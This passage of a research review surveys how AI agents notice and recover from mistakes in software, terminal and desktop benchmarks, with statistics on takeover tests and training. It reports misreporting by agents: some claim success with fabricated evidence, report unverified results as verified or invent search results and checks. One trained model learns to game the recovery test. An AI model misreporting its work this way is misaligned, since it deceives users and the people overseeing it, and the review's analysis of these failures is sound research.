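- While looking for the cause, it opens a firewall port that it never closes.
- It stops the sales-report program to free memory and never notices the problem, so the run fails.

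| Counting rule | Errors | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages only | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| All wrong actions | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| First serious mistake, judged by the final grade | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The last rule gives 0% even though the agent repaired its first serious mistake, because a later, unrelated mistake made the run fail. The rule can also overstate recovery, since the run would have passed with the firewall port still open if the agent had left the sales program alone.

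Human annotators agree fairly well on where a run went wrong. Li et al. and Rahman et al. both report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 for this judgment, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In CUADebug, two annotators independently chose the same step in 85.8% of 204 failures.

Language models are much worse at finding the first mistake in a failed run. When Rahman and colleagues asked six models to do this, the best found the exact step in 26.8% of SWE-bench runs and 32.3% of Terminal-Bench runs, though GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time. In CUADebug, the best models with tools for inspecting screenshots chose the same step as the human annotators in 29.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's failures. Newer models may do better. Several of the counts below rely on labels from models, but recognising a printed error message is much easier than finding the first wrong decision.

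### First mistakes in software and terminal runs

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 trajectories, mostly from Terminal-Bench (1,851) and SWE-bench (565). After a first mistake, the agent went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. When agents noticed a mistake, it was usually after the environment printed an error. They caught it unprompted in about one run in seven.

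The recovery rate was 72% on SWE-bench and 19% on Terminal-Bench. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because failing tests and error reports in software projects reveal mistakes that the agent overlooks in its reasoning. The software agents overlooked the mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they usually solved the task.

Feedback may well matter, but task difficulty could produce the same gap. Under this definition, recovery requires solving the whole task, so agents will seem to recover less often on harder tasks. Terminal-Bench also gives agents plenty of error messages. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery results directional because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

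Their step labels also show that mistakes cluster. In software runs, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning could contribute, but so could ordinary dependence between steps. An agent that has edited the wrong file will keep taking wrong steps until it discovers the mistake, even if its earlier errors don't affect how well it reasons.

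In about 43% of the failed runs, annotators found no single mistake that started the failure, and the analysis of first mistakes excludes these runs.

### Failed edits in 2024

The earliest detailed figures cover only syntax errors introduced by edits. *SWE-agent* (2024) describes a harness for SWE-bench that rejects any edit that would introduce such an error and tells the agent why. Without this check, the share of tasks solved fell from 18.0% to 15.0%, so signalling an otherwise silent error helped.

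GPT-4 Turbo had at least one edit rejected in 1,185 of 2,294 runs. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one rejection. Across all runs, the model recovered from 810 series of rejected edits and failed to recover from 555, a recovery rate of 59%. In runs where the model solved the task, the rate was 77% (104 of 135).

In these figures, a recovery is a series of rejected edits followed immediately by an accepted one. If the agent reread the file before trying again, the series counted as unsuccessful, although rereading is often sensible. An accepted edit only has to be valid code, so it may still contain the wrong fix.

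Current models make far fewer syntax errors, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Agents' tendency to repeat failed actions, which contributed to some of the figures, persisted longer. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that tried and failed 183 times to replace text in one file before it reached its cost limit.

An agent can also damage work that was already right. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examines 914 failures on SWE-bench Verified caused by poor edits. In 39.7% of them, the agent reached the correct code but then abandoned or broke its progress. In five runs, it had produced a patch identical to the human fix. The main problem in these runs was that the agent did not recognise a correct solution, which a count of repaired errors would not show.

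### Errors in passed and failed runs

Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) covers all kinds of errors in 1,805 runs by eight models on 99 tasks from the company's own coding benchmark. A language model extracted about 4,000 errors from the trajectories and judged whether the agent recovered from each.

| | Passed runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per run | 2.09 | 2.71 |
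| Share recovered | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unrecovered errors per run (calculated) | 0.10 | 0.72 |

Snorkel AI concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates success from failure. The arithmetic seems to support this. If failed runs had as few errors as passed ones but kept their own recovery rate, they would have an average of 0.55 unrecovered errors per run. If they made as many errors as they do now but recovered from 95% of them, the average would be 0.14.

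But a run fails if it leaves an error unrepaired in something the tests check, so the passed runs are bound to have a high recovery rate. Even if every agent were equally good at repairs, the runs in which repairs happened to succeed would pass more often. Snorkel AI also sells data and test environments, and its article recommends that developers train models on error recovery and ends by offering to supply the data and environments.

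Comparing models avoids most of this circularity because the comparison includes both passed and failed runs. Qwen 3 Coder and Nemotron 3 Nano made almost the same number of errors per task (3.04 and 2.97), but Qwen recovered from 83.5% of them and Nemotron from 70.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest errors per task (2.09) and recovered from the largest share (87.0%). So the models differed in both e and r, at least based on the labelling model's labels.

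Recovery also depended heavily on the type of error. Mistakes in calling commands made up 37% of errors, and agents recovered from 85% of them. Agents recovered from 96% of errors in which a program lacked permission to run, since one standard command fixes the problem. They recovered from 16% of failures to resolve another computer's name to an address, though that sample was small, at 38. Snorkel AI attributes such network failures to the infrastructure, which would make many of them external faults that no agent could repair. Counting them together with agents' own mistakes lowers the apparent recovery rate.

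Because so many of these errors come with a clear message, the count gives little information about latent errors. An agent that misreads a specification and then writes code that runs without errors may produce no message for the labelling model to find.

### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) also looked for latent errors in *Failure as a Process*. They studied 1,794 runs of seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run and decided the final labels.

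The annotators marked three points in each of the 1,184 failed runs. The *decisive error* is the mistake that determined the failure, which may not be the first mistake in the run. *Lock-in* is the point after which the annotators saw no further correct attempt at recovery. The third point is the first visible sign that something was wrong.

In one run, the agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built the whole site in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6. No error message revealed that the agent was in the wrong place until step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

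Copying the finished pages into the right folder would presumably still have worked at step 23. Lock-in therefore describes the agent's behavior and doesn't show that recovery was impossible. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that by "unrecoverable" they mean only that they saw no recovery from the error.

Across the failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Agents therefore often had time left when the evidence appeared. They used it in different ways:

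| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Some agents noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it and repaired the wrong problem. This group used more steps than any other, so a long repair attempt does not by itself indicate good recovery. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed ones took 12.

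More steps would probably not have made many of these runs succeed. In CodeTracer, Li and colleagues tested agents under different step limits. GPT-5 solved 47.1% of tasks within 40 steps and the same share within 150, while Claude Sonnet 4 improved only from 38.0% to 41.7%. Agents that had settled on a wrong explanation tended to spend the extra steps on more searching and trial edits.

The agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

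The comparison is uneven, which weakens it as evidence that successful agents pay more attention to errors. Zhao and colleagues counted only responses made before recovery became impossible. A successful run never reaches that point, so its agent presumably had the whole run to respond, while the agent in a failed run often had only about a dozen steps. The gap of 55 percentage points is still large enough that some of it probably reflects a real difference in attention to errors.

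Zhao and colleagues also classified the causes of the decisive errors. In 57.9% of failed runs, the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it could have used, while in 32.8% it lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption. For example, one agent read the message "sudo: not found", which means a program for running commands as administrator is not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder it needed, and created the folder somewhere else.

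That agent had a false belief about an environment whose rules never changed, and it could have tested the belief by trying the same command without sudo. Terminal-Bench therefore contains cases in which agents need to revise a belief, but its score doesn't separate them from failures with other causes.

Detecting such errors during a run is difficult even for a separate observer. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs and asked whether each had already passed lock-in. When it answered yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the locked-in runs. Listing the task's requirements helped, because some mistakes can be recognized only by knowing what the agent was supposed to do.

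### Desktop failures and a small model

On OSWorld, the causes of failure have shifted since 2024, when clicking in the wrong place caused most of them. The 204 failures in CUADebug come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 (144), Gemini 2.5 Pro (30) and Qwen 3.5 (30). Human annotators attributed 110 to reasoning and control, which includes poor plans, forgotten requirements and misjudged progress. Another 36 began when the model misread the screen, and only 25 began with a wrong click or similar slip. The environment or the benchmark caused 13, and the remaining 20 fit none of these categories.

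Zhang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue working on 144 tasks it had failed to complete in 50 steps. It completed 12.5% of them and corrected its original mistake in 33 runs (23%). When it also received a human annotator's diagnosis and suggested correction, it completed 29.2% and corrected the original mistake in 67 runs. Finding the cause was therefore part of the difficulty, but the agent still left more than half of the mistakes uncorrected after being told about them.

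A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, recovered even less reliably. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) examined the model's ordinary runs before training it to recover better. The tasks came from BFCL-v3, which tests calling software functions, and τ²-Bench, which tests customer service. GPT-5.6 Terra judged which steps were wrong and whether the agent later corrected them.

| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
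| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Steps that were wrong | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Wrong steps later corrected | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Runs with errors in which all were corrected | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The model corrected individual steps about equally often on the two tests, but it rarely repaired a whole τ²-Bench run, probably because those runs contained more errors. The overall rate of 18.7% is far below Snorkel AI's figures, but the model is small, the tasks are different and the judges used different standards. Rates can be even lower when researchers deliberately restore mistakes. Hu and colleagues, for example, report 4.5% for agents without hints.

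### Evidence that agents had but did not use

Many agents fail even though their own trajectory contains the evidence they need. Li and colleagues call this an evidence-to-action gap. In their coding runs, agents often found the relevant information but did not use it to make the right change.

The most detailed figures come from an analysis of 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026. The runs are of multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles exchange messages. Who&When, a public collection in which agents answer research questions, supplied 88 of the runs. The other seven came from MAD, a public collection that includes programming tasks. None of the runs comes from SWE-bench, OSWorld or Terminal-Bench.

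A separate instance of Claude read each run and filled in a form with 38 fields. The fields covered where the error entered, what contradicted it, whether anyone noticed, how the agents responded and whether the response worked. Claude had to cite a particular step or line for most fields about events in the run.

The errors occurred early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 42% of runs, the first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it never ran. The error then usually spread through the agents' plans and messages until it appeared in the final answer.

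In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those, no agent acted on it:

- In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it.
- In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. For example, an agent assigned to check some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.
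- In 7 runs, an agent acted on the evidence, but the run still failed.

In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence the agent needed to avoid the error was already available when it made the error, so these failures are not purely failures of recovery.

The agent that made the error or the one coordinating the work flagged a problem in 17 runs, a tool or checking program did in 9, and another agent did in 3, for a total of 29 runs (31%). The agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Only four responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false belief, so the same loop returned in another form.

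The complete absence of successful repairs is not very surprising, because Wang and colleagues selected only failed runs and recorded the earliest fault whose effects reached the failure. A fault that the agents had fully repaired could hardly meet that description. Some failed runs did include such repairs. Human annotators had earlier marked a decisive mistake in each Who&When run, and in 11 runs Claude chose a later step. In most of those 11, the agents had repaired the mistake the annotators had marked and then failed because of another.

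This problem affects the figures on unused evidence less, but they lack a comparison with successful runs, and agents that succeed may also ignore much contrary evidence. Hindsight may also have inflated these figures, as it may have in SWE-Marathon and OSWorld 2.0.

Relying on a language model adds further uncertainty, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often it agrees with human annotators using the same form. They do compare the step Claude chose with the step humans labeled in 88 Who&When runs. The two matched exactly in 45% of runs and were within one step of each other in 59%. Some difference is expected because the human annotators looked for the mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, while Claude looked for the earliest fault.

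Some recorded failures did not end with an agent's decision. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by the Magentic-One system, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent and ended its work. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The original human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's annotations.

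Claude also judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, it judged that the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the restored agents would have repeated the error. Wang and colleagues did not test these judgements by rerunning the agents.

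## Tests that start agents in the middle of a failed run

In a takeover test, an agent starts in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong and has to finish the task. This can show whether an agent would have recovered with another chance or a useful hint, which reading a trajectory cannot show.

### How a takeover test works

In one failed run in OS-RecoveryEval, the takeover test that Hu and colleagues built, the user had asked for a memo on his most expensive recurring charges and a post about them on a professional network. The bank's website listed seven automatic payments, but the agent opened none of them and left the site at step 14. At step 32 it typed four invented subscriptions into the memo. It saved the memo at step 54 and published the post at step 64.

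Turning a failure like this into a test takes five steps:

1. Annotators find the root mistake, which Hu and colleagues define as the earliest action that the agent never undoes and without which it could still have solved the task. Here it is step 14.
2. They repair any unrelated slips before that point, so that the run contains exactly one root mistake.
3. The test software restores the original snapshot and replays the recorded actions up to the mistake, plus a chosen number of further steps. This number is the takeover depth.
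4. The new agent receives the instruction and the recorded history, rewritten in its own format as if it had taken those steps itself.
5. The agent continues until it stops or runs out of budget, and the grader applies the original task's criteria.

At depth 0, the new agent would take over just after the old one left the bank's site. At depth 25, it would take over after step 39, with the invented subscriptions already in the memo. It would then have to go back to the bank's site and open the seven payments, because rewording the memo would not help.

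The replay works only if the same actions always have the same effects. A recorded action is often a click at a certain position on the screen. If an update notice covers the button during the replay, the click hits the notice, and the new agent starts from a different state than the recorded one. Designers therefore switch off updates and notifications and have people confirm that the replayed state matches the recording.

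Many runs still cannot be replayed reliably. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed successful desktop runs three times each and kept only those that succeeded every time, which left 64.4% of their cases. This filter removes the least predictable environments, where agents may need recovery most. A test with a rule change could still be replayable if the designer scripted the change to happen at the same step each time, but the tests described here use only mistakes that agents made themselves.

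### What a failed history does to the next agent

Letta built an early takeover test, Recovery-Bench, by running a weak model, GPT-4o mini, on Terminal-Bench and keeping its failed runs (*Introducing Recovery-Bench*, 2025). Five other models then had to continue from the state in which each run had ended. Letta did not search for the root mistake in each run.

The models averaged 26.3% from a clean start and 11.2% in recovery. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third, while GPT-5, which had solved only 20.2% of tasks from a clean start, rose to first. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving tasks.

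The drop probably overstates the effect of the mistakes, because the two averages may not cover the same tasks. Every recovery task is one that GPT-4o mini failed, but the clean average comes from the original Terminal-Bench setting, and Letta doesn't say that it recalculated the figure for the failed tasks alone. Suppose GPT-4o mini had solved 10% of the tasks and the other models had solved all of those too. On the remaining tasks, their clean average would be (26.3 − 10) / 90, or 18.1%. More than half of the apparent drop would then come from harder tasks. The choice of tasks could also have affected the ranking, and so could chance, since the benchmark has only about 80 tasks.

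Another of Letta's comparisons avoids this problem because it uses the same failed runs in every condition. The new agent received either the environment alone, the environment with a summary of the earlier actions, or the environment with the full list of actions. Models did best with the environment alone and worst with the full list. The record of failed attempts seems to have misled these models more than it helped them avoid repeating mistakes, though they were much weaker than current models.

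In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt the same phone tasks from the beginning, from just before another run's first error, and from just after it. The table gives success rates on the 312 cases in which a language model located the error.

| Agent | From the beginning | Just before the error | Just after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.0% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
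| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.8% | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| FinalRun with Gemini Flash 3.0 | 68.3% | 43.3% | 39.1% |

An agent that starts just before the error inherits only correct work, so the task should be easier than from the beginning. But FinalRun, a harness for phone agents, scored 25 points lower from there than from the beginning, and only another 4 points lower when it started after the error. Most of the loss therefore came from continuing a run it had not started, though without the middle column it would look like a severe weakness in error recovery.

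The two stronger Gemini models lost little or nothing at either stage. But these errors may be milder than those in OS-RecoveryEval. Lim and colleagues count the earliest step that fails to advance the task as the error, even if the original agent could easily have corrected it. In this comparison, the new agent also takes over immediately after that step.

Inheriting another agent's history is a realistic problem. Lim and colleagues point out that some systems give a task to a cheap model first and, if it gets stuck, pass the task and its history to a stronger one.

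*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes one remedy. When its system predicts that a software agent will fail, it starts a new attempt without the old history, including the reasoning behind the earlier work. It still offers the agent the earlier code changes as an optional, unverified patch.

An agent that takes over a failed run can save a lot of work by keeping the existing code. *SWE-Residual* (2026) collects 198 states in which an agent submitted its work as complete but failed the tests. Most come from DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, where the median state passes 98.4% of the tests. In 53.3% of the DeepSWE states, only one to three tests still fail. In those cases, the new agent may need to find and change only a few lines.

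### How recovery changes with takeover depth

If an agent misses a mistake at first, it may build more work on it and make it harder to repair. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GUI-RobustEval to measure this, using 1,216 cases from OSWorld in which an agent takes over a failed run. The failed runs come from 12 agents, and the takeovers occur at depths of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

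The table gives success rates for five of the agents tested. The last column gives the share of takeovers in which the agent recognised in its first written thought that something had gone wrong.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 65.4% |
| Jedi-7B with GPT 5.1 | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
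| OpenCUA-32B | 45.5% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 25.9% | 50.3% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 28.7% | 15.6% | 8.1% | 10.4% | 5.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

Success fell substantially within five steps. Bu and colleagues suggest this happens because the environment drifts further from the goal and the additional history misleads the agent. They describe depth 0 once as a takeover right after the mistake and once as a takeover with only correct steps in the history. If the second description is right, the fall from depth 0 to depth 1 includes the effect of the mistake itself. Under either description, success declined from depth 1 to depth 5, from 46.1% to 33.5% for Qwen3-VL-Plus.

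Noticing a mistake did not guarantee success. In the Jedi set-up, GPT 5.1 plans the actions and a smaller model works out where to click. This set-up noticed mistakes about as often as GPT 5.1 alone but succeeded more than twice as often. Bu and colleagues take this to mean that Jedi is better at recovering from the mistakes it notices. However, Jedi was already more than twice as successful at depth 0, and both set-ups' success rates had fallen by about half at depth 5. Its advantage may therefore come from clicking more accurately in general.

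GUI-Owl-7B noticed only 5.9% of the errors but still completed 8–16% of the tasks at depths 1 to 5, although Bu and colleagues call awareness a prerequisite for recovery. The model may have noticed some errors after its first thought, or fixed some without recognising them, for example by setting an option again because the task required it.

The agents' success rate depended heavily on the kind of mistake. On average, five leading agents completed 43.1% of cases in which the original agent had chosen the wrong button or menu item. They completed only 12.7% of cases in which it had worked on the wrong file, cells or slide, and 16.7% of those in which it had misunderstood the user's goal. Choosing the wrong button often has a visible effect, but every screen may look normal while an agent edits the wrong file.

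Comparisons between agents are less certain than the trend for any one agent. The test has to convert the histories into each agent's format, and Bu and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect some agents more than others. This could partly explain GPT 5.1's low scores.

Hu and colleagues started each agent from its own failed runs, so no agent had to continue from another agent's history. Their 184 tasks take place in a simulated personal workspace with up to 17 applications, and runs average about 60 steps. They created 2,250 takeover states from 619 failed runs by six models, with the agent taking over up to 25 steps after the original mistake. The harness shows the agent only the last 20 screenshots, so after 25 steps it can no longer see the screenshot of that mistake.

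The table gives the number of takeovers in which the agent completed the whole task without any hint, out of the number tested. The last column also includes depths 5 and 15.

| Agent | Depth 0 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 | Depth 25 | All depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15/51 | 5/23 | 2/11 | 0/7 | 33/139 (23.7%) |
| GPT 5.5 | 7/27 | 3/14 | 0/3 | 0/2 | 15/69 (21.7%) |
| Kimi K3 | 10/59 | 3/29 | 1/16 | 0/10 | 21/175 (12.0%) |
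| EvoCUA-32B | 11/149 | 5/108 | 2/77 | 0/61 | 28/613 (4.6%) |
| OpenCUA-72B | 3/166 | 0/124 | 0/82 | 0/63 | 3/683 (0.4%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2/167 | 0/103 | 0/58 | 0/37 | 2/571 (0.4%) |

GPT 5.5 recognised an earlier problem more often than the other five, but still in only 37.7% of its takeovers, even when recognition at any point in the run counted. Many of the mistakes had few signs the agents could notice, and 60% surfaced only at the final step of the original runs.

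No agent recovered at depth 25. Hu and colleagues attribute this largely to the loss of the screenshot, since recovery had declined only gradually up to depth 20. But the numbers are too small to establish a sudden drop. The three strongest models had just 19 takeovers at depth 25, two of them by GPT 5.5. Across all six models, agents recovered from 5 of 247 states at depth 20 and 0 of 180 at depth 25. If depth made no difference, all five recoveries would still fall at depth 20 about 6% of the time.

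The deeper cases also involve different mistakes, because Hu and colleagues leave out takeovers that would begin after the mistake had become obvious. Only well-hidden mistakes remain at depth 25, so some of the decline with depth may come from harder cases rather than longer delays. Keeping the depth at 25 and changing only how many screenshots the agent receives would test the role of screenshots more directly.

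### Noticing, locating and repairing

An agent can fail a takeover because it missed the mistake, looked for it in the wrong place or failed to repair it. To tell these causes apart, Hu and colleagues ran every takeover three times from the same state. They gave the agent no hint in one run, told it that an earlier step contained an error in another, and in the third also told it the step number, the application and the type of error.

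| Agent | No hint | Told that an error exists | Told its location and type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| All six agents | 4.5% | 6.4% | 10.0% |

Telling each of these three models that an error existed raised recovery by about 6 points, and telling it the error's location and type added another 11 to 14. Locating the mistake was therefore a larger obstacle than noticing it, much as in StaminaBench.

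Even when told where the mistake happened, these three models failed in 58–69% of takeovers. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of repair, but the agent still has to do some of the diagnosis. In the bank example, it would be told that something went wrong at step 14 on the bank's website, but not about the seven payments. An agent can also repair the original mistake and then fail because of a new one. The failure rate is therefore an upper limit on how often repair was the obstacle.

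The two hints helped with different types of error. At depth 0, agents recovered 48 times without a hint, and 33 of those recoveries were from execution errors, such as a misplaced click or a typing mistake. Neither hint increased recoveries from execution errors. Telling agents that an error existed led to 15 more recoveries, 13 of them from perception errors, such as a misread value. Telling them where the error was led to another 23, 19 of them from planning errors. No agent recovered from a planning error without a hint, perhaps because an agent that follows a bad plan correctly sees nothing on the screen that contradicts it.

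Even when told where the mistake was, agents rarely recovered from mistakes about when to stop, such as declaring success too early or repeating an action until the budget ran out. These mistakes caused 23.5% of the original failures but accounted for only 2 of the 86 recoveries at depth 0 with the full hint.

Hu and colleagues also tracked which applications agents used after taking over. In 1,539 of the takeovers, the mistake had spread to at least one other application. Without a hint, agents returned to the application where the mistake began in 33% of these runs. In the other 67%, they worked only on later results, such as the memo or the post, and none of these runs succeeded.

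When given the location, agents returned to it in 93% of runs. They recovered in only about one in ten of those runs, roughly the same share as when they returned without a hint. So the hint helped by sending more agents to the right place, but they still usually failed to repair the damage or finish the task.

### Why strong agents get harder tests

GPT 5.5 completed 85.0% of the workspace tasks from a clean start and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 68.9%. Their recovery rates are almost equal, but they aren't directly comparable because the two agents faced different failures. Hu and colleagues tested an agent's recovery only on tasks it had failed in all three of its clean attempts. This left only 27 tasks for GPT 5.5, compared with 166 for OpenCUA-72B. In comparing these two models, Hu and colleagues note that a better agent's remaining failures are likely to be harder.

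This selection also makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. GPT 5.5 completes 85.0% of all tasks and has a recovery rate of 21.7%, but the recovery rate covers only tasks on which it had failed all three of its clean attempts. It would probably have had a low chance of success on a fourth clean attempt too. Human annotators had also removed the unrelated mistakes, so a takeover could even be easier than a clean start. To find out how much of the difficulty came from the remaining mistake, Hu and colleagues would have had to start the same agents just before it, as Lim and colleagues did.

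Bu and colleagues give every agent the same failures, which makes the comparison fairer but means that most agents have to continue a history they did not write. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem, but each agent takes a different test. Running both versions with the same agents would show how much the choice affects the results.

### Training agents on recoveries

Hu and colleagues also tested whether training could improve recovery. They combined OSWorld tasks into 477 longer workflows, had agents attempt them and replayed the failed runs up to various points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then tried to recover from those points with increasingly detailed hints. If it failed every time, a stronger model tried instead. This produced 8,577 successful recoveries, which Hu and colleagues used to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after removing the hints.

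The table compares this training with two alternatives that used the same amount of text. In one, the model trained only on successful runs without mistakes. In the other, Hu and colleagues left out the checks that confirm the combined workflows are sound.

| Training data | Noticed the error | Recovered | Success from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.8% | 0.35% | 9.2% |
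| Successful runs only | 22.2% | 0.35% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries from checked workflows | 31.9% | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| Recoveries from unchecked workflows | 23.8% | 13.0% | 17.2% |

Training on successful runs improved the clean-start score by almost half but did not change the recovery rate. A model can get better at tasks without getting better at repairing its mistakes, which is consistent with the formula for errors and repairs. Training on recoveries improved both scores, though the model still never recovered at depths 20 and 25.

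The model trained on unchecked workflows had the highest recovery rate, but it detected fewer errors and did worse from a clean start than the model trained on checked ones. Hu and colleagues explain that it had learned to redo earlier work indiscriminately. This habit helps in the test because every takeover contains a mistake, but it wastes effort and can cause damage when the earlier work is correct. A takeover test can therefore reward an agent for assuming that earlier work is wrong. Adding takeovers from runs without mistakes would reveal this habit.

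Bu and colleagues found a similar limit in their own training data. With 100,000 training steps, their model completed 21.4% of OSWorld tasks when 10% of the steps involved reflecting on a mistake. When 30% did, it completed 14.8%, which was worse than with no such steps.

In another experiment, the model trained on checked recoveries started from states in Kimi K3's failed runs. It recovered 26 of them (14.9%), compared with 21 (12.0%) for Kimi K3, although Kimi K3 is far better from a clean start. The difference is only five states, and the selection of failures favoured the trained model, because Kimi K3 had already failed each of these tasks three times.

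### Restoring an earlier state or repairing forward

The takeover tests above grade whether the agent finishes the task. ReTrace, a test by Bang and colleagues, instead checks whether the agent can return to the state before the mistake, which they treat as recovery.

Comparing screenshots would not be enough to judge this, because two states can look the same and still differ in a hidden setting or file. Bang and colleagues therefore also compare what happens next. Suppose a recorded, successful run passes through the state sₖ and then continues with the actions aₖ, …, a_T. An agent that has gone off course brings the environment into a state s′. It has restored sₖ if two conditions hold:

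G(aₖ, …, a_T replayed from s′) = 1 and screenshot(s′) ≈ screenshot(sₖ)

Here G is the original task's grader, which returns 1 for success. Replaying the recorded keystrokes can expose mistakes that aren't visible on the screen. For example, suppose the next recorded steps are to press the down key eleven times and edit the line there. If the agent has accidentally added a blank line higher up, outside the visible part of the file, the screen may look right, but the recorded keystrokes will edit the wrong line.

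Bang and colleagues create the mistakes by instructing the agent to go off course at some point in one of its own successful runs. This gives them a known target state, but a deliberate detour may differ from a mistake the agent makes because it misunderstood something.

Bang and colleagues then compare spontaneous recovery, in which the agent continues with the user's task, with instructed recovery, in which it is told to return to the target state. Instructed agents did better by an average of 17.86 percentage points across OSWorld and a similar Windows benchmark. They conclude that many agents have an ability to recover that they seldom use.

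The instructed agent has a large advantage in this comparison because it is told that something went wrong and receives a screenshot of the state it should restore. An agent in ordinary use would have to detect the error and work out which state to restore, so part of the gap reflects missing information rather than a failure to use an ability the agent already has.

ReTrace may also undercount spontaneous recovery. Claude Sonnet 4.6 restored the target state in 27.0% of cases when it could take up to two steps, but in only 6.4% when it could take ten. GPT-5.4 fell from 17.9% to 5.2%. The agents probably undid some of the detours and then continued the task, as the user had asked. They would then have left the target state by the tenth step, and ReTrace would have counted the attempt as a failure. This is more plausible than extra time making the agents worse at repairing mistakes.

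An agent can also reach the goal without restoring the earlier state. If it has typed a wrong number into a spreadsheet and saved the file, it can correct the number and save again. The file's history will differ from the original run's, but the user has what they need. Agents that rarely restore the earlier state unprompted in ReTrace may therefore still recover well, in that they reach the goal.

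Returning to an earlier state can still be useful. Bang and colleagues took 83 failed OSWorld runs by EvoCUA-32B and gave the agent up to five new attempts. Attempts that resumed partway through the run succeeded more often than those that started over, especially when the agent had only one or two attempts. Here the software restored the earlier state exactly, which undid the mistake but kept the agent's correct work.

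The benefit largely disappeared when agents had to restore the state themselves. When a separate model monitored for errors and chose where to return to, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on OSWorld rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of two runs that differed by about as much as these changes, so neither change is clearly real. Sometimes the agent restored the wrong state and then acted as if it had restored the right one.

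Lim and colleagues compared rewinding, which returns the agent to the state before its error, with leaving the error in place and supplying one good corrective action. They measured, in percentage points, how much more the corrective action helped than a poor action at the same point.

| Steps before the error | Gain from rewinding | Gain from a good corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 8.8 | −1.0 |
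| 4–6 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 7 or more | 3.4 | 5.9 |

Rewinding helped most after early errors, but repairing forward helped more when the error came late, possibly because an agent rewound to a late point still has to work with another agent's long history.

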